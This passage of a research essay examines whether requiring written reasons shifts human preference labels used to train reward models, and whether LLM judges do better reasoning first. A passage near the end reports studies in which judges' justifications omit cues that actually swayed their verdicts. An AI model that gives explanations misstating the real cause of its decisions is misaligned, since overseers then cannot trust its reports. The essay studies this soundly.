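The search task had right answers, and the workers' job was to find the evidence for them on the page. A student asked why she likes a jam isn't looking for evidence that someone else could check.

Carelessness was also a much greater threat on Mechanical Turk than in the jam study, where students tasted the jams with an experimenter present. This could reconcile the two results. Suppose a share g of labels are careless and right half the time, while careful labels are right with probability a. Then

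accuracy = 0.5g + a(1 − g).

For a matter of taste, a label can be considered right if it matches what the annotator prefers when nobody asks her to explain. Suppose careful judgments are right 80% of the time and guesses 50%. Suppose also that requiring reasons distorts careful judgments, lowering their accuracy to 75%, but makes annotators guess less often. In an inattentive crowd, where guesses fall from 30% of labels to 10%, overall accuracy rises from 71% to 72.5%. In an attentive group, where guesses fall from 5% to zero, it drops from 78.5% to 75%. So an employer could see labels improve overall even though the requirement made the careful annotators less accurate.

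Kutlu and colleagues left subjective tasks without an expert standard to future work. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to give subjective labels with or without reasons. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) studies ratings of how harmful ambiguous social media posts are, where an annotator's background may affect how they interpret a post. But both of its groups have to write a rationale of at least 50 words, so it can't show the effect of requiring one. Van der Velden and colleagues ran annotation experiments in the Netherlands and the United States, but they varied whether annotators could see which political actor had made a statement, not whether they had to give reasons.

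The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Annotators could be randomly assigned to three groups, all of which rate short poems. One group would only rate them, another would also mark the lines that explain each rating, and the third would also copy out two lines chosen by the experimenter. The copying group would do similar work and look at the text, but wouldn't have to explain anything. A week later, everyone would rate the same poems again without giving reasons. If marking lines mainly prevents carelessness, the marking group's first ratings should predict its later ones better than the rating-only group's do, and about as well as the copying group's. If marking lines temporarily distorts people's tastes, the marking group's first ratings should be worse predictors than the copying group's.

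## Reward-model preference data collected with required rationales

Two AI responses to the same prompt usually differ in ways an annotator can check, such as whether a date is right, and in ways she can only judge, such as whether the tone suits the question. Requiring a rationale might help her with the first kind, as it seemed to with search ratings, but distort her judgement of the second. NVIDIA has published two sets of preference labels in which annotators had to write a reason for every choice.

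### NVIDIA's two datasets

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released what they believed was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. Annotators from the contractor Scale AI read a prompt and two responses, and scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They couldn't call it a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences, but they could say that neither response was valid.

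The annotators' guidelines gave first priority to following the prompt's instructions, then to factual correctness, formatting and clarity. When two responses tied on everything else, annotators were supposed to prefer the shorter one. The guidelines gave little advice on writing the justifications, which averaged about four sentences.

The successor dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators. Its rules for the justification are stricter. Annotators had to write one or two sentences, starting with a statement such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". They also had to avoid vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that", which rules out "I just liked this one more". An annotator who can't explain her preference therefore has to find something more specific to write,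 or change her mind. Wilson and colleagues would expect easily verbalized attributes to gain weight in such cases.

In both sets of guidelines, the justification explains a ranking the annotator has already made. By then, she has done a good deal of analysis. In the newer dataset, annotators also wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful each response was, and had to keep their ranking consistent with their helpfulness scores. In the older one, preferences correlated 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. So the scores may have largely determined the ranking before anyone justified it. These annotators resemble the students who rated every item of information about their courses at least as much as they resemble the students who wrote reasons.

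Neither set of guidelines tells annotators that they can't change a ranking once they start to explain it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3* that annotators could review both responses before finalising their longer comments on each one, which kept them from being too harsh about minor faults. An annotator who is free to revise can correct a careless label while writing, but she can also persuade herself to change a sound one.

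*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the contractor checked the attribute scores that annotators gave in the older project. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the contractor removed work by annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The contractor and the researchers together discarded about half of all annotations. The description concerns the scores, so it is unclear whether reviewers also read the justifications. But an annotator who expects a review has some reason to choose a response she can defend.

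For both preference datasets, the researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. In the older dataset, this raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dropping pairs whose labels averaged out to a tie raised it to 0.88. Selecting labels that agree necessarily raises agreement, so these figures aren't evidence that writing justifications made annotators more consistent.

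### What annotators wrote about

Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what the older dataset's justifications mentioned. Helpfulness appeared in 77.5% of them and correctness in 61.4%, but qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness appeared in only 5.9%. Earlier work had found that such qualities influence people's judgements considerably, so the researchers take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance.

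The guidelines may have made annotators care less about friendliness. Or annotators may have kept choosing the friendlier response but written about something else, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings. The justifications would look the same in both cases. To tell which happened, the researchers would have to score the responses for friendliness and estimate from the labels how much it influenced annotators' choices.

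Some evidence suggests that instructions affect what annotators write. In the newer dataset, 38.0% of justifications for coding tasks contained words about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general tasks. Wang and colleagues think this is because the coding guidelines told annotators to check whether the code had enough comments. But coding responses also differ from other responses, so the guidelines may not fully explain the gap.

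A similar problem affects a larger difference within the newer dataset, between its English-language and multilingual tasks. Annotators mostly expressed clear preferences on the English-language tasks, while the most common result on the multilingual tasks was close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two contractors may have trained people to give stronger or weaker judgements. But the contractor alone can't explain the difference, because Scale AI, which handled the English-language tasks, also collected the older dataset, where results cluster around a tie as well. Their other suggestion, that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced responses of similar quality, fits better because those prompts came from the same source as the older dataset's.

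The best reward model that NVIDIA trained on the older dataset used the helpfulness scores and preference labels but not the text of the justifications. Writing justifications could therefore affect that model only by changing the scores or labels. Neither dataset can show whether it did, because neither had a control group of annotators who didn't have to write justifications. The claim that required rationales distort preference labels is an inference from experiments on preferences for jam, posters and other things.

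### A shift in weights compared with random mistakes

Suppose response A has a better tone than response B by 1 point, and B is better by 0.8 on something an annotator can check, such as how many of the requested details it includes. An annotator who gives both attributes a weight of 1 values A more by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she chooses A with probability

sigmoid(0.2) = 0.55.

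Now suppose she has to justify her choice, and this lowers her weight on tone to 0.4 and raises the other to 1.6. The difference becomes 0.4 × 1 − 1.6 × 0.8 = −0.88, and she chooses A with probability

sigmoid(−0.88) = 0.29.

If annotators were instead careless, keeping their original weights but flipping 20% of their labels at random, the share of labels favouring A would be 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53, so A would still lead, but by less.

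With 100 labels, chance typically moves the observed share by about five percentage points, so a response with a true share of 53% could easily fall below 50%. But the typical error drops to half a point with 10,000 labels, which makes A's lead clear. A developer who knows that 20% of the labels were flipped can also recover the original figure, since (0.53 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.55. If the annotators' weights have shifted, however, collecting 10,000 labels from them only gives a more precise estimate of 29%. The developer needs labels from people who didn't have to give reasons to discover that the figure used to be 55%.

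Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction about annotators whose judgement changes under stress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model fitted to people's preferences. If the effects of stress are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act like noise, and more labels reduce their influence. If they persistently push judgements in one direction, averaging doesn't remove them, even when every annotator works alone. The paper presents the effect of stress as a hypothesis and doesn't study rationales, but the same statistical argument applies to anything that moves most annotators in the same direction.

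Writing reasons might not move all annotators in the same direction, since thinking about reasons made people's weights for cartoon faces less consistent. Suppose half the annotators shift towards the checkable attribute, as before, and the other half shift equally far towards tone, giving tone a weight of 1.6 and the checkable attribute 0.4. The second half choose A with probability sigmoid(1.28) = 0.78. The average across all annotators is 0.54, almost the same as before anyone gave reasons.

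NVIDIA's guidelines make it more likely that rationales shift annotators' preferences in the same direction, because they give everyone the same priorities and discourage vague reasons. Combining several labels can enlarge the shift. If a developer takes the majority vote of three annotators, A wins 57% of the time under the original weights and 21% of the time under the shifted ones.

With equal weights, people tend to choose A whenever its lead on tone is larger than B's lead on the checkable attribute. With the shifted weights, A's lead on tone has to be more than four times as large. Only the pairs between these two thresholds reverse, so the shift is hard to notice. It is especially hard to notice if the developer tests the reward model on more labels that came with rationales, because those labels contain the same shift and a model that has learned it will look accurate. Wu's experiment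 with randomly reversed labels is a poor guide to this kind of error, because random reversals don't consistently favor one attribute.

The weights in this example are invented, and the change from 0.55 to 0.29 is large. If the weights moved only to 0.9 and 1.1, the difference would be 0.9 − 0.88 = 0.02, and A would be barely ahead.

### Evidence that the way people are asked changes their labels

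In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how annotators choose. The annotators compared short stretches of play from games. In one game, a car loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

People can judge such a stretch in more than one way. Suppose one car makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. Another makes three moves straight towards the goal, for a total of −3. Someone who adds up the points so far will prefer the car with the coins. But that car is now six moves further from the goal, and if there are no more coins it will finish four points behind. Someone who judges how close each driver came to the best possible decisions will prefer the car that headed for the goal.

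The researchers tried three ways to get people to use a particular method. They showed some people the relevant totals, trained others to apply the method, and changed only the wording of the question for the rest. Showing people the totals and training them both brought their choices close to the intended method. Rewording the question also moved choices toward it, but the effect was statistically significant only for some methods in some settings. When trained people had to apply their training to a new game, their choices did not follow one of the methods at all, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

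The rules of the game determine how much each outcome is worth, so people could change their answers without changing their values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as useful because it could give developers labels that better fit the formula they use to train a reward model. It also means that an interface can produce a consistent preference that people would not otherwise have expressed. The researchers also cite experiments in which annotators who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

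But the effect may not carry over directly to ordinary comparisons of AI responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that annotators usually compare single responses, and for single decisions the different methods give much the same answer. Their experiments also didn't ask anyone to justify a choice.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the answers developers treat as preferences may not be preferences. They looked for annotators who answered inconsistently in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency pushes ratings in a particular direction rather than being random.

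The shift in the averages doesn't prove that by itself. On a scale with fixed ends, random answers pull the average towards the middle. If careful annotators give a prompt 80 on average, and 30% of annotators answer at random and average 50, the overall average is 71. Leaving out the random answers raises it by nine points, even though they favoured neither side. The reversed verdicts are harder to explain this way. With enough annotators, random answers can bring a majority closer to half but not past it, while with only a few per prompt, some verdicts will reverse by chance. Inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the others, so leaving them out can remove real disagreement along with the noise.

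Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether people give the same answer when they see an item again later, with different wording, or in a different order. They acknowledge that consistency isn't enough, since an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers to the wrong question. Required rationales could create this problem, because an annotator who has to explain herself each time may think of the same attributes each time. Her answers could then become more consistent while drifting further from what she would otherwise prefer. Repeating the task can reveal this only if she doesn't have to give reasons the second time.

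Neither Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nor Ghafouri and colleagues compared people who gave reasons with people who didn't. Together, their studies make it plausible that the collection method affects labels, but the size and direction of any effect of rationales remain unknown.

### When a shifted label is a better one

A shift from tone to checkable details could be a mistake or an improvement, depending on what the developer wants the label to record. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions the designers have agreed to respect.

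If annotators are extending the designers' judgement, their labels should be assessed against the designers' priorities. NVIDIA's guidelines put correctness ahead of clarity, so an annotator who changes her label because she notices a factual error while writing her justification has done what the designers wanted. The fall from 0.55 to 0.29 would then be an improvement, provided the designers would choose B. The designers can check by labelling some pairs and seeing whether annotators who gave reasons agree with them more than those who didn't. If the designers care about tone as much as about details, the annotators who gave reasons will agree with them less.

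When preference data is used as evidence about facts, a rationale probably helps for the same reasons that an excerpt might help with search results. When the data is used to predict what users will like, an annotator who hasn't written a rationale may do better, because people don't normally justify their reaction to a chatbot's answer before deciding whether they like it. This depends on which reactions the developer cares about. A user may enjoy a friendly answer and discover a week later that half of it was wrong. An annotator who looked for errors instead of going by her first impression would have predicted that disappointment.

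The hardest question is whether a changed label has authority as the annotator's own judgement. Jurors discuss their reasons before they vote, and most people think this makes the verdict more legitimate. An annotator who changes her mind after thinking about her reasons may likewise be giving her considered judgement. The new label is less clearly her own judgement if she switched because the guidelines didn't allow "I think that" as a rationale, or because she expected a reviewer to prefer the other response. One way to tell is to ask her again later, with no rationale required and no reviewer. If she stands by the new label, there is a good case for counting it as hers.

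Coyne also points out that agreement between annotators is a sensible check when they are applying the designers' standards or reporting facts, but not when they represent a population with varied tastes. NVIDIA's removal of outlying labels makes sense if those annotators misread the guidelines. If they simply prefer a different tone, it excludes people whose tastes the reward model was supposed to learn.

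Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions and collect each in the way that suits it. A developer could require a reason when annotators judge correctness and take a quick, unexplained preference on tone. The developer would then have to decide openly how much weight to give tone relative to correctness. When annotators give a single overall label, each makes that decision herself, and asking for reasons may change it without anyone noticing.

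### Other ways to collect reasons

The simplest safeguard is to lock each label before the annotator writes anything, so that writing the rationale can't change it. But annotators soon learn that they will always have to explain their choice, and Simonson's students chose differently when they expected to justify themselves. The habit of looking for reasons may also carry over from one pair to the next. In NVIDIA's newer dataset, the average annotator labelled at least about 20 pairs, which is enough practice to learn what makes a convenient justification.

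Locking the label also prevents an annotator who spots a false claim while writing from correcting her choice. It would be better to save the first label and let her add a revised one. The developer could then see how often annotators change their minds, and whether they mostly switch to more accurate responses or to ones that are easier to defend. Annotators might choose the first label less carefully if they know they can revise it, so some pairs should end without a chance to revise.

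Developers could also ask for reasons on a random tenth of the pairs. If this affects only those pairs, and by as much as in the example with A and B, the overall share choosing A would be 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.52, so A would stay ahead. If annotators learn which pairs need a reason only after choosing, they may still prepare to justify every choice. If they learn beforehand, the other pairs are less likely to be affected, and the developer can compare labels given with and without reasons. That comparison takes almost no extra work, although habits formed on the pairs that need reasons could carry over to the other pairs and make the difference look smaller.

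Another option is to have one group of annotators choose and a separate group explain. The first group writes nothing, so its labels should be close to unexplained preferences. The explanations would be less useful because they can't show what influenced the person who chose, though they may help train a model that writes critiques. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can sound convincing when they explain choices they didn't make. NVIDIA had a related problem when it asked one group to comment on responses and another to edit them according to the comments. Wang and colleagues report that, early on, editors often made the changes they thought necessary instead of the ones the comments called for.

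Marked excerpts fall in between. An annotator who has to highlight a false sentence must at least find one, and a reviewer can check it quickly. But a response's tone may depend on all of its sentences, and an annotator can't highlight something the response left out. If she has to mark a passage every time, she may give more weight to faults confined to one passage. NVIDIA's guidelines for the newer dataset include a checkbox for missing information, which could deal with omissions. A similar checkbox for overall impression would let her record that she preferred the feel of a response without inventing a more specific reason.

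The best choice depends on why the developer wants reasons. If the aim is only to catch careless annotators, it might be enough to repeat a few pairs later or include some with an obvious right answer, without asking anyone to explain their preferences.

### A test with two groups

An experiment could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning annotators to two groups. Both would read the same pairs of responses and choose the better one. Before choosing, one group would write one or two sentences about why they preferred a response, as in NVIDIA's newer dataset. The other group would write a similar amount on an unrelated subject.

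In most pairs, one response should have the better tone and the other should be better on something checkable. A pretest with different people could identify pairs for which about half choose each response. The main result would be how often each group chooses the response with the checkable advantage.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

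(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

independent comparisons. An effect as large as the one in the invented example, a change from 55% to 29%, would need only about 55 per group. A small pilot study could therefore rule out a very large effect cheaply.

Several choices by one person tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent. If each annotator labels 20 pairs, and the correlation between two of her choices is 0.05, the experiment needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many comparisons, or about 3,050 per group from just over 150 annotators. The experiment should also use hundreds of different pairs. Otherwise the result might depend on the particular pairs, the same weakness as in the jam study.

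A week later, everyone would label the same pairs again, without writing anything or seeing their earlier answers. If giving reasons changes preferences only temporarily, the group that wrote them should move back towards the other group's choices, whereas the groups should still differ if the change lasts. As in the proposed test with poems, the researchers could also check how well each group's first answers predict its later ones.

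A lasting difference would be the hardest to interpret. Annotators might have reached a more considered view, or they might remember what they wrote and want to stay consistent. The researchers could reduce the role of memory by adding new pairs in the second session. They could also come closer to the poster experiment by having some annotators submit their own questions, use the answers, and then say which answer they would want again.

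In some of the pairs, one response should contain a planted factual error, and the two should otherwise be equally good. These pairs have a right answer, so they would show whether writing reasons helps people catch mistakes. The same annotators might become more accurate on these pairs and rely less on tone when judging the others, and reporting only one overall figure could obscure both effects.

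People who have to write reasons may be more likely to drop out, as seems to have happened in some Mechanical Turk experiments. Having both groups write about the same amount should help. Researchers should also have everyone label a few pairs before assigning groups, to check whether the people who finished in each group were alike to begin with.

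## Language models that give reasons before they judge

LLM judges now often replace annotators, as Ni, Fan and colleagues note in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025). A developer can tell a judge to name the better response immediately or to write out its reasons first (chain-of-thought reasoning).

Language models allow some comparisons that psychologists can't run with people. A student who has explained her taste in jam can't taste the same jams again as if nobody had asked, so Wilson and Schooler had to compare different students. A model carries nothing over from one run to the next unless the developer supplies it. The same model can therefore judge the same pair hundreds of times, both with and without being asked for reasons first, though the results are evidence about only that model.

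### Faces that fit the same description

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, appear to have been the first to test whether these human findings also hold for models. They gave models six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, with and without an instruction to reason first.

One task adapts the experiments in which people described a bank robber and then tried to pick him out. A model received a picture of a face and had to find the same person among five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In each of the 500 problems, all the faces had the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type.

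| Model | Answered at once | Reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8% | 13.8% |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2% | 6.0% |

All six models did worse after reasoning, though the drop for InternVL2 Llama3 76B could easily be chance. The two InternVL2 results say little about recognising faces anyway, because weak models often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. The other four are more informative. Suppose that in a share h of problems, writing leads GPT-4o to choose from its description alone, which means guessing among five matching faces, and that it otherwise does as well as before. Then

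0.64(1 − h) + 0.20h = 0.512,

so h is about 0.29. Relying on the description in three problems out of ten would be enough to explain the drop.

Reasoning also hurt performance in two tasks without pictures. In one, models had to learn the categories of ten vehicles. A simple rule worked for eight of them, and the licence plate identified all ten. When GPT-4o answered immediately, it learned all ten in about three passes. When it reasoned first, it usually stopped improving at eight because it kept applying the rule. This resembles giving too much weight to an attribute that is easy to put into words. A prompt that firmly told the models to match licence plates removed the harm, so the problem was which strategy they wrote down.

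Models did not consistently show the human pattern on the remaining three tasks. Reasoning made no reliable difference when they judged how far to fill a cup so that it would spill at the same tilt as another. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, while two other models got slightly worse.

The last task, choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features, is the closest to a preference. Reasoning mostly helped here, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the closest choices from 50% to 62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that people do badly because they can't remember all the features, whereas a model has the whole list in its input. But people and models may not differ in this way, since the advantage people had when distracted rather than deliberating mostly vanished in larger experiments. The "best" apartment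 was the one whose features GPT-4o rated highest overall, so the task measures agreement with those ratings rather than anyone's taste.

Liu and colleagues argue that psychology is a good guide to where reasoning hurts models. Their 50 comparisons showed a larger average loss in performance than any of 100,000 random samples from an earlier collection of comparisons. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 50 comparisons come from only six tasks, and results on the same task tend to be similar.

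### The same pairs judged both ways

None of those tasks involves comparing two AI responses. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four language models judge pairs of responses for which people's preferences were already known, both with and without writing a brief explanation first. Wang, Zhang and Choi also recorded the probability that each model gave to every possible score or verdict.

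When the judges scored responses from 1 to 9 and the researchers averaged the scores, weighted by probability, the judges were more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one response at a time, agreed with the preference labels on 79.3% of pairs without an explanation and 72.7% with one. When it had to name the better of two responses, it was more accurate with an explanation (74.2%) than without one (68.6%). GPT-4o did slightly better without an explanation on the same pairs.

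Explanations always narrowed the spread of the probabilities. When GPT-4o picked the better response, the average standard deviation of its verdict fell from 0.065 without an explanation to 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An example shows why this can do harm. Suppose a judge that answers at once gives A a 60% chance and B 40%. If it writes first, its reasons favour A in 60% of runs and B in the rest, and it then picks the response its reasons favour 99% of the time. Over many runs, A still wins

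0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598,

or about 60%. But Wang, Zhang and Choi had each judge write a single explanation, made up of the most probable word at each step. In the example, that explanation would favour A and put its chance at 99%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 60% is a lead of 0.4 points and 99% is a lead of 4.6, so a reward model fitted to the second figure would learn that a close contest was a rout. Sampling many explanations and averaging the verdicts would bring back the 60%.

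Their results suggest that much of the damage comes from losing the finer information in each judge's distribution of scores. Dropping the explanation improved accuracy by 1.4 points on average when the researchers used only the most probable score, which discards that information anyway, and by 6.5 points when they used the whole distribution.

Results differ for models built to reason at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on and off. The table shows the results for the largest, which has four billion parameters.

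| Measure | Answered at once | Reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy, difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy, safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Accuracy, reasoning tasks | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| Same verdict after the responses swap places | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Same verdict after padding the worse response | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning made this judge more accurate and less sensitive to position and length. On safety, a written checklist helped more, raising accuracy to 95.3%. The smallest model's accuracy stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety, with or without reasoning.

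Both studies compared writing reasons with writing nothing. But writing any text gives the model more computation before its verdict, which might help regardless of what the text is about. An easy control would be to have the judge first write a few paragraphs on an unrelated subject.

Other comparisons suggest that the gain in robustness is less general. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that reasoning models were less prone to several biases than their counterparts, but that length and position still swayed LLM judges. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models were more robust than ordinary ones only on factual questions, and they tended to favour whichever response came later. Phrases that imitate reasoning, such as "wait, let me think", also influenced verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing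 the explanation made most judges less consistent, but on hard comparisons a few of the strongest were as consistent as before or slightly more so.

### Mathematics and short stories

Reasoning helps most when the model can check whether an answer is correct. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that it improves verdicts on mathematics and code, adds little when the better answer is obvious, and sometimes hurts by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Wilson and Schooler proposed a similar explanation for their jam results.

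The closest equivalent of the jam study for language models uses short stories. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories written for the same prompt on Reddit and counted the one with clearly more upvotes as preferred. Readers can upvote without explaining why. The researchers trained some reward models to name the better story directly and others to write reasons first. On 2,480 new pairs, the best of the direct models agreed with readers about 78% of the time, while those that reasoned first reached 72%. With that many pairs, chance would typically change the difference by only about 1.2 points.

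The reward models learned to imitate explanations written by another model, GPT-4.1, and better explanations might have lowered their scores less. Fein and colleagues think written reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories, and reversing about 11% of the direct models' verdicts at random would lower their score from 78% to 72%. A consistent shift towards some feature that is easy to write about could produce the same fall. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the changed verdicts mostly favour one kind of story.

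*Beyond Correctness* (2025) suggests the opposite. On pairs of texts chosen so that neither was objectively better, reward models that reason explicitly agreed with people 81.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for models that only output a score. But these were different models with different training, so reasoning may not explain the gap. In *RMGAP* (2026), the models that write out their judgements were the ones that did badly on writing, possibly because the texts were long. LitBench is the better test of reasoning itself, because it trained both kinds of model on the same stories.

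Where people's tastes differ, a model needs to predict how they split as well as what the majority prefers. Ni and colleagues asked models to predict what share of annotators would choose each label, using data on hate speech, emotions and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 preferences. On items that divided the annotators, telling an ordinary model to reason first improved its predictions in 70% of comparisons. But models trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer beat ordinary models in only 18%. The second figure compares different models, so the training may not be the only reason for the result. Still, a model that has learned to look for the right answer may be badly suited to a question on which people split evenly.

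### Reward models trained to reason

Developers have started to build reward models that always reason before giving a verdict. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a typical method, in which a model first learns to imitate good examples of reasoning, then goes through reinforcement learning with recorded preference labels as the right answers. *JudgeLRM* (2025) reports that small judges trained by reinforcement learning outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model.

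Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning ends in the recorded label, so it should weed out explanations that lead a model away from annotators' choices. There was no such training in the psychology experiments, where nobody told the jam students which reasons led to good ratings.

Training a language model to give reasons before it judges can't correct the human choices it learns from. *Think-RM* (2025) trains reasoning reward models on HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators had to justify every label. If that requirement shifted their preferences, the training rewards reasoning that arrives at the shifted labels.

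*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a model that gives an immediate verdict and reasons only if its confidence is too low. This saves computation, but reasoning then affects mainly the close pairs, where a verdict is easiest to reverse. A developer who stored the verdicts from before and after reasoning could measure how often they differ, and in which direction.

### Changed verdicts and missing causes

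Accuracy figures don't show how often giving reasons changes a verdict. GPT-4o correctly named the better of two responses on 88.6% of pairs with an explanation and 90.5% without one. The two instructions could have produced different verdicts on anywhere from 1.9% of pairs, if the errors overlapped as much as possible, to 20.9% (11.4% + 9.5%), if none overlapped. To measure the effect of giving reasons, researchers would have to compare the verdicts pair by pair and count how often two runs under the same instruction differ.

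An explanation can also misstate the cause of a verdict without having changed the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added labels to responses, for example dating one to 2025 and the other to 1950. Judges consistently favoured the response labelled as newer but never mentioned the label in their justifications. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a similar method and asks for the verdict before the reason. A reason given after the verdict can't have influenced it, so this design tests whether explanations are accurate, not whether giving them alters judgement. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) separately measures how an irrelevant cue affects the explanation and the decision, since it may alter either or both.

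A model that gives a wrong verdict may still have had the information to get it right. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a small classifier applied to a judge's internal activity often matched people's judgments better than the judge's own verdict did, at least on pairs designed to mislead. Whether the judges use that information is still unknown.

### Why people and models may fail for different reasons

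Liu and colleagues say they don't claim that models and people work in the same way. Two very different systems can fail at the same task. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe language as compression that discards detail. In the face task, only the discarded detail distinguishes the candidates, so any system that relies on a description will do badly.

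That reliance seems to arise differently in witnesses and models. A witness can no longer see the robber, but a model still has the picture in its input when it answers. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) finds that models refer to the picture less and less as their written reasoning continues. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), showing the picture again at intervals partly repaired the loss.

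Wilson and colleagues think a person's usual evaluation returns some weeks after she gives reasons. A model returns to its starting state as soon as the text of its reasons is deleted, because writing them doesn't change its parameters. A model also doesn't live with a poster after choosing it, so it has no equivalent of post-choice satisfaction.

Language models may give reasons that closely resemble people's simply because they learn from text that people wrote, including many reviews, and so mention the features that people find easy to put into words. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) also point out that both people and models do better on some problems when they think step by step, but that it is unclear whether the gains rest on similar principles.

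A developer could still use judges to try out the two-group experiment proposed for annotators. If judges moved towards the response with the checkable advantage after writing reasons, that would be a good reason to run the experiment with annotators, but it wouldn't predict what they would do.
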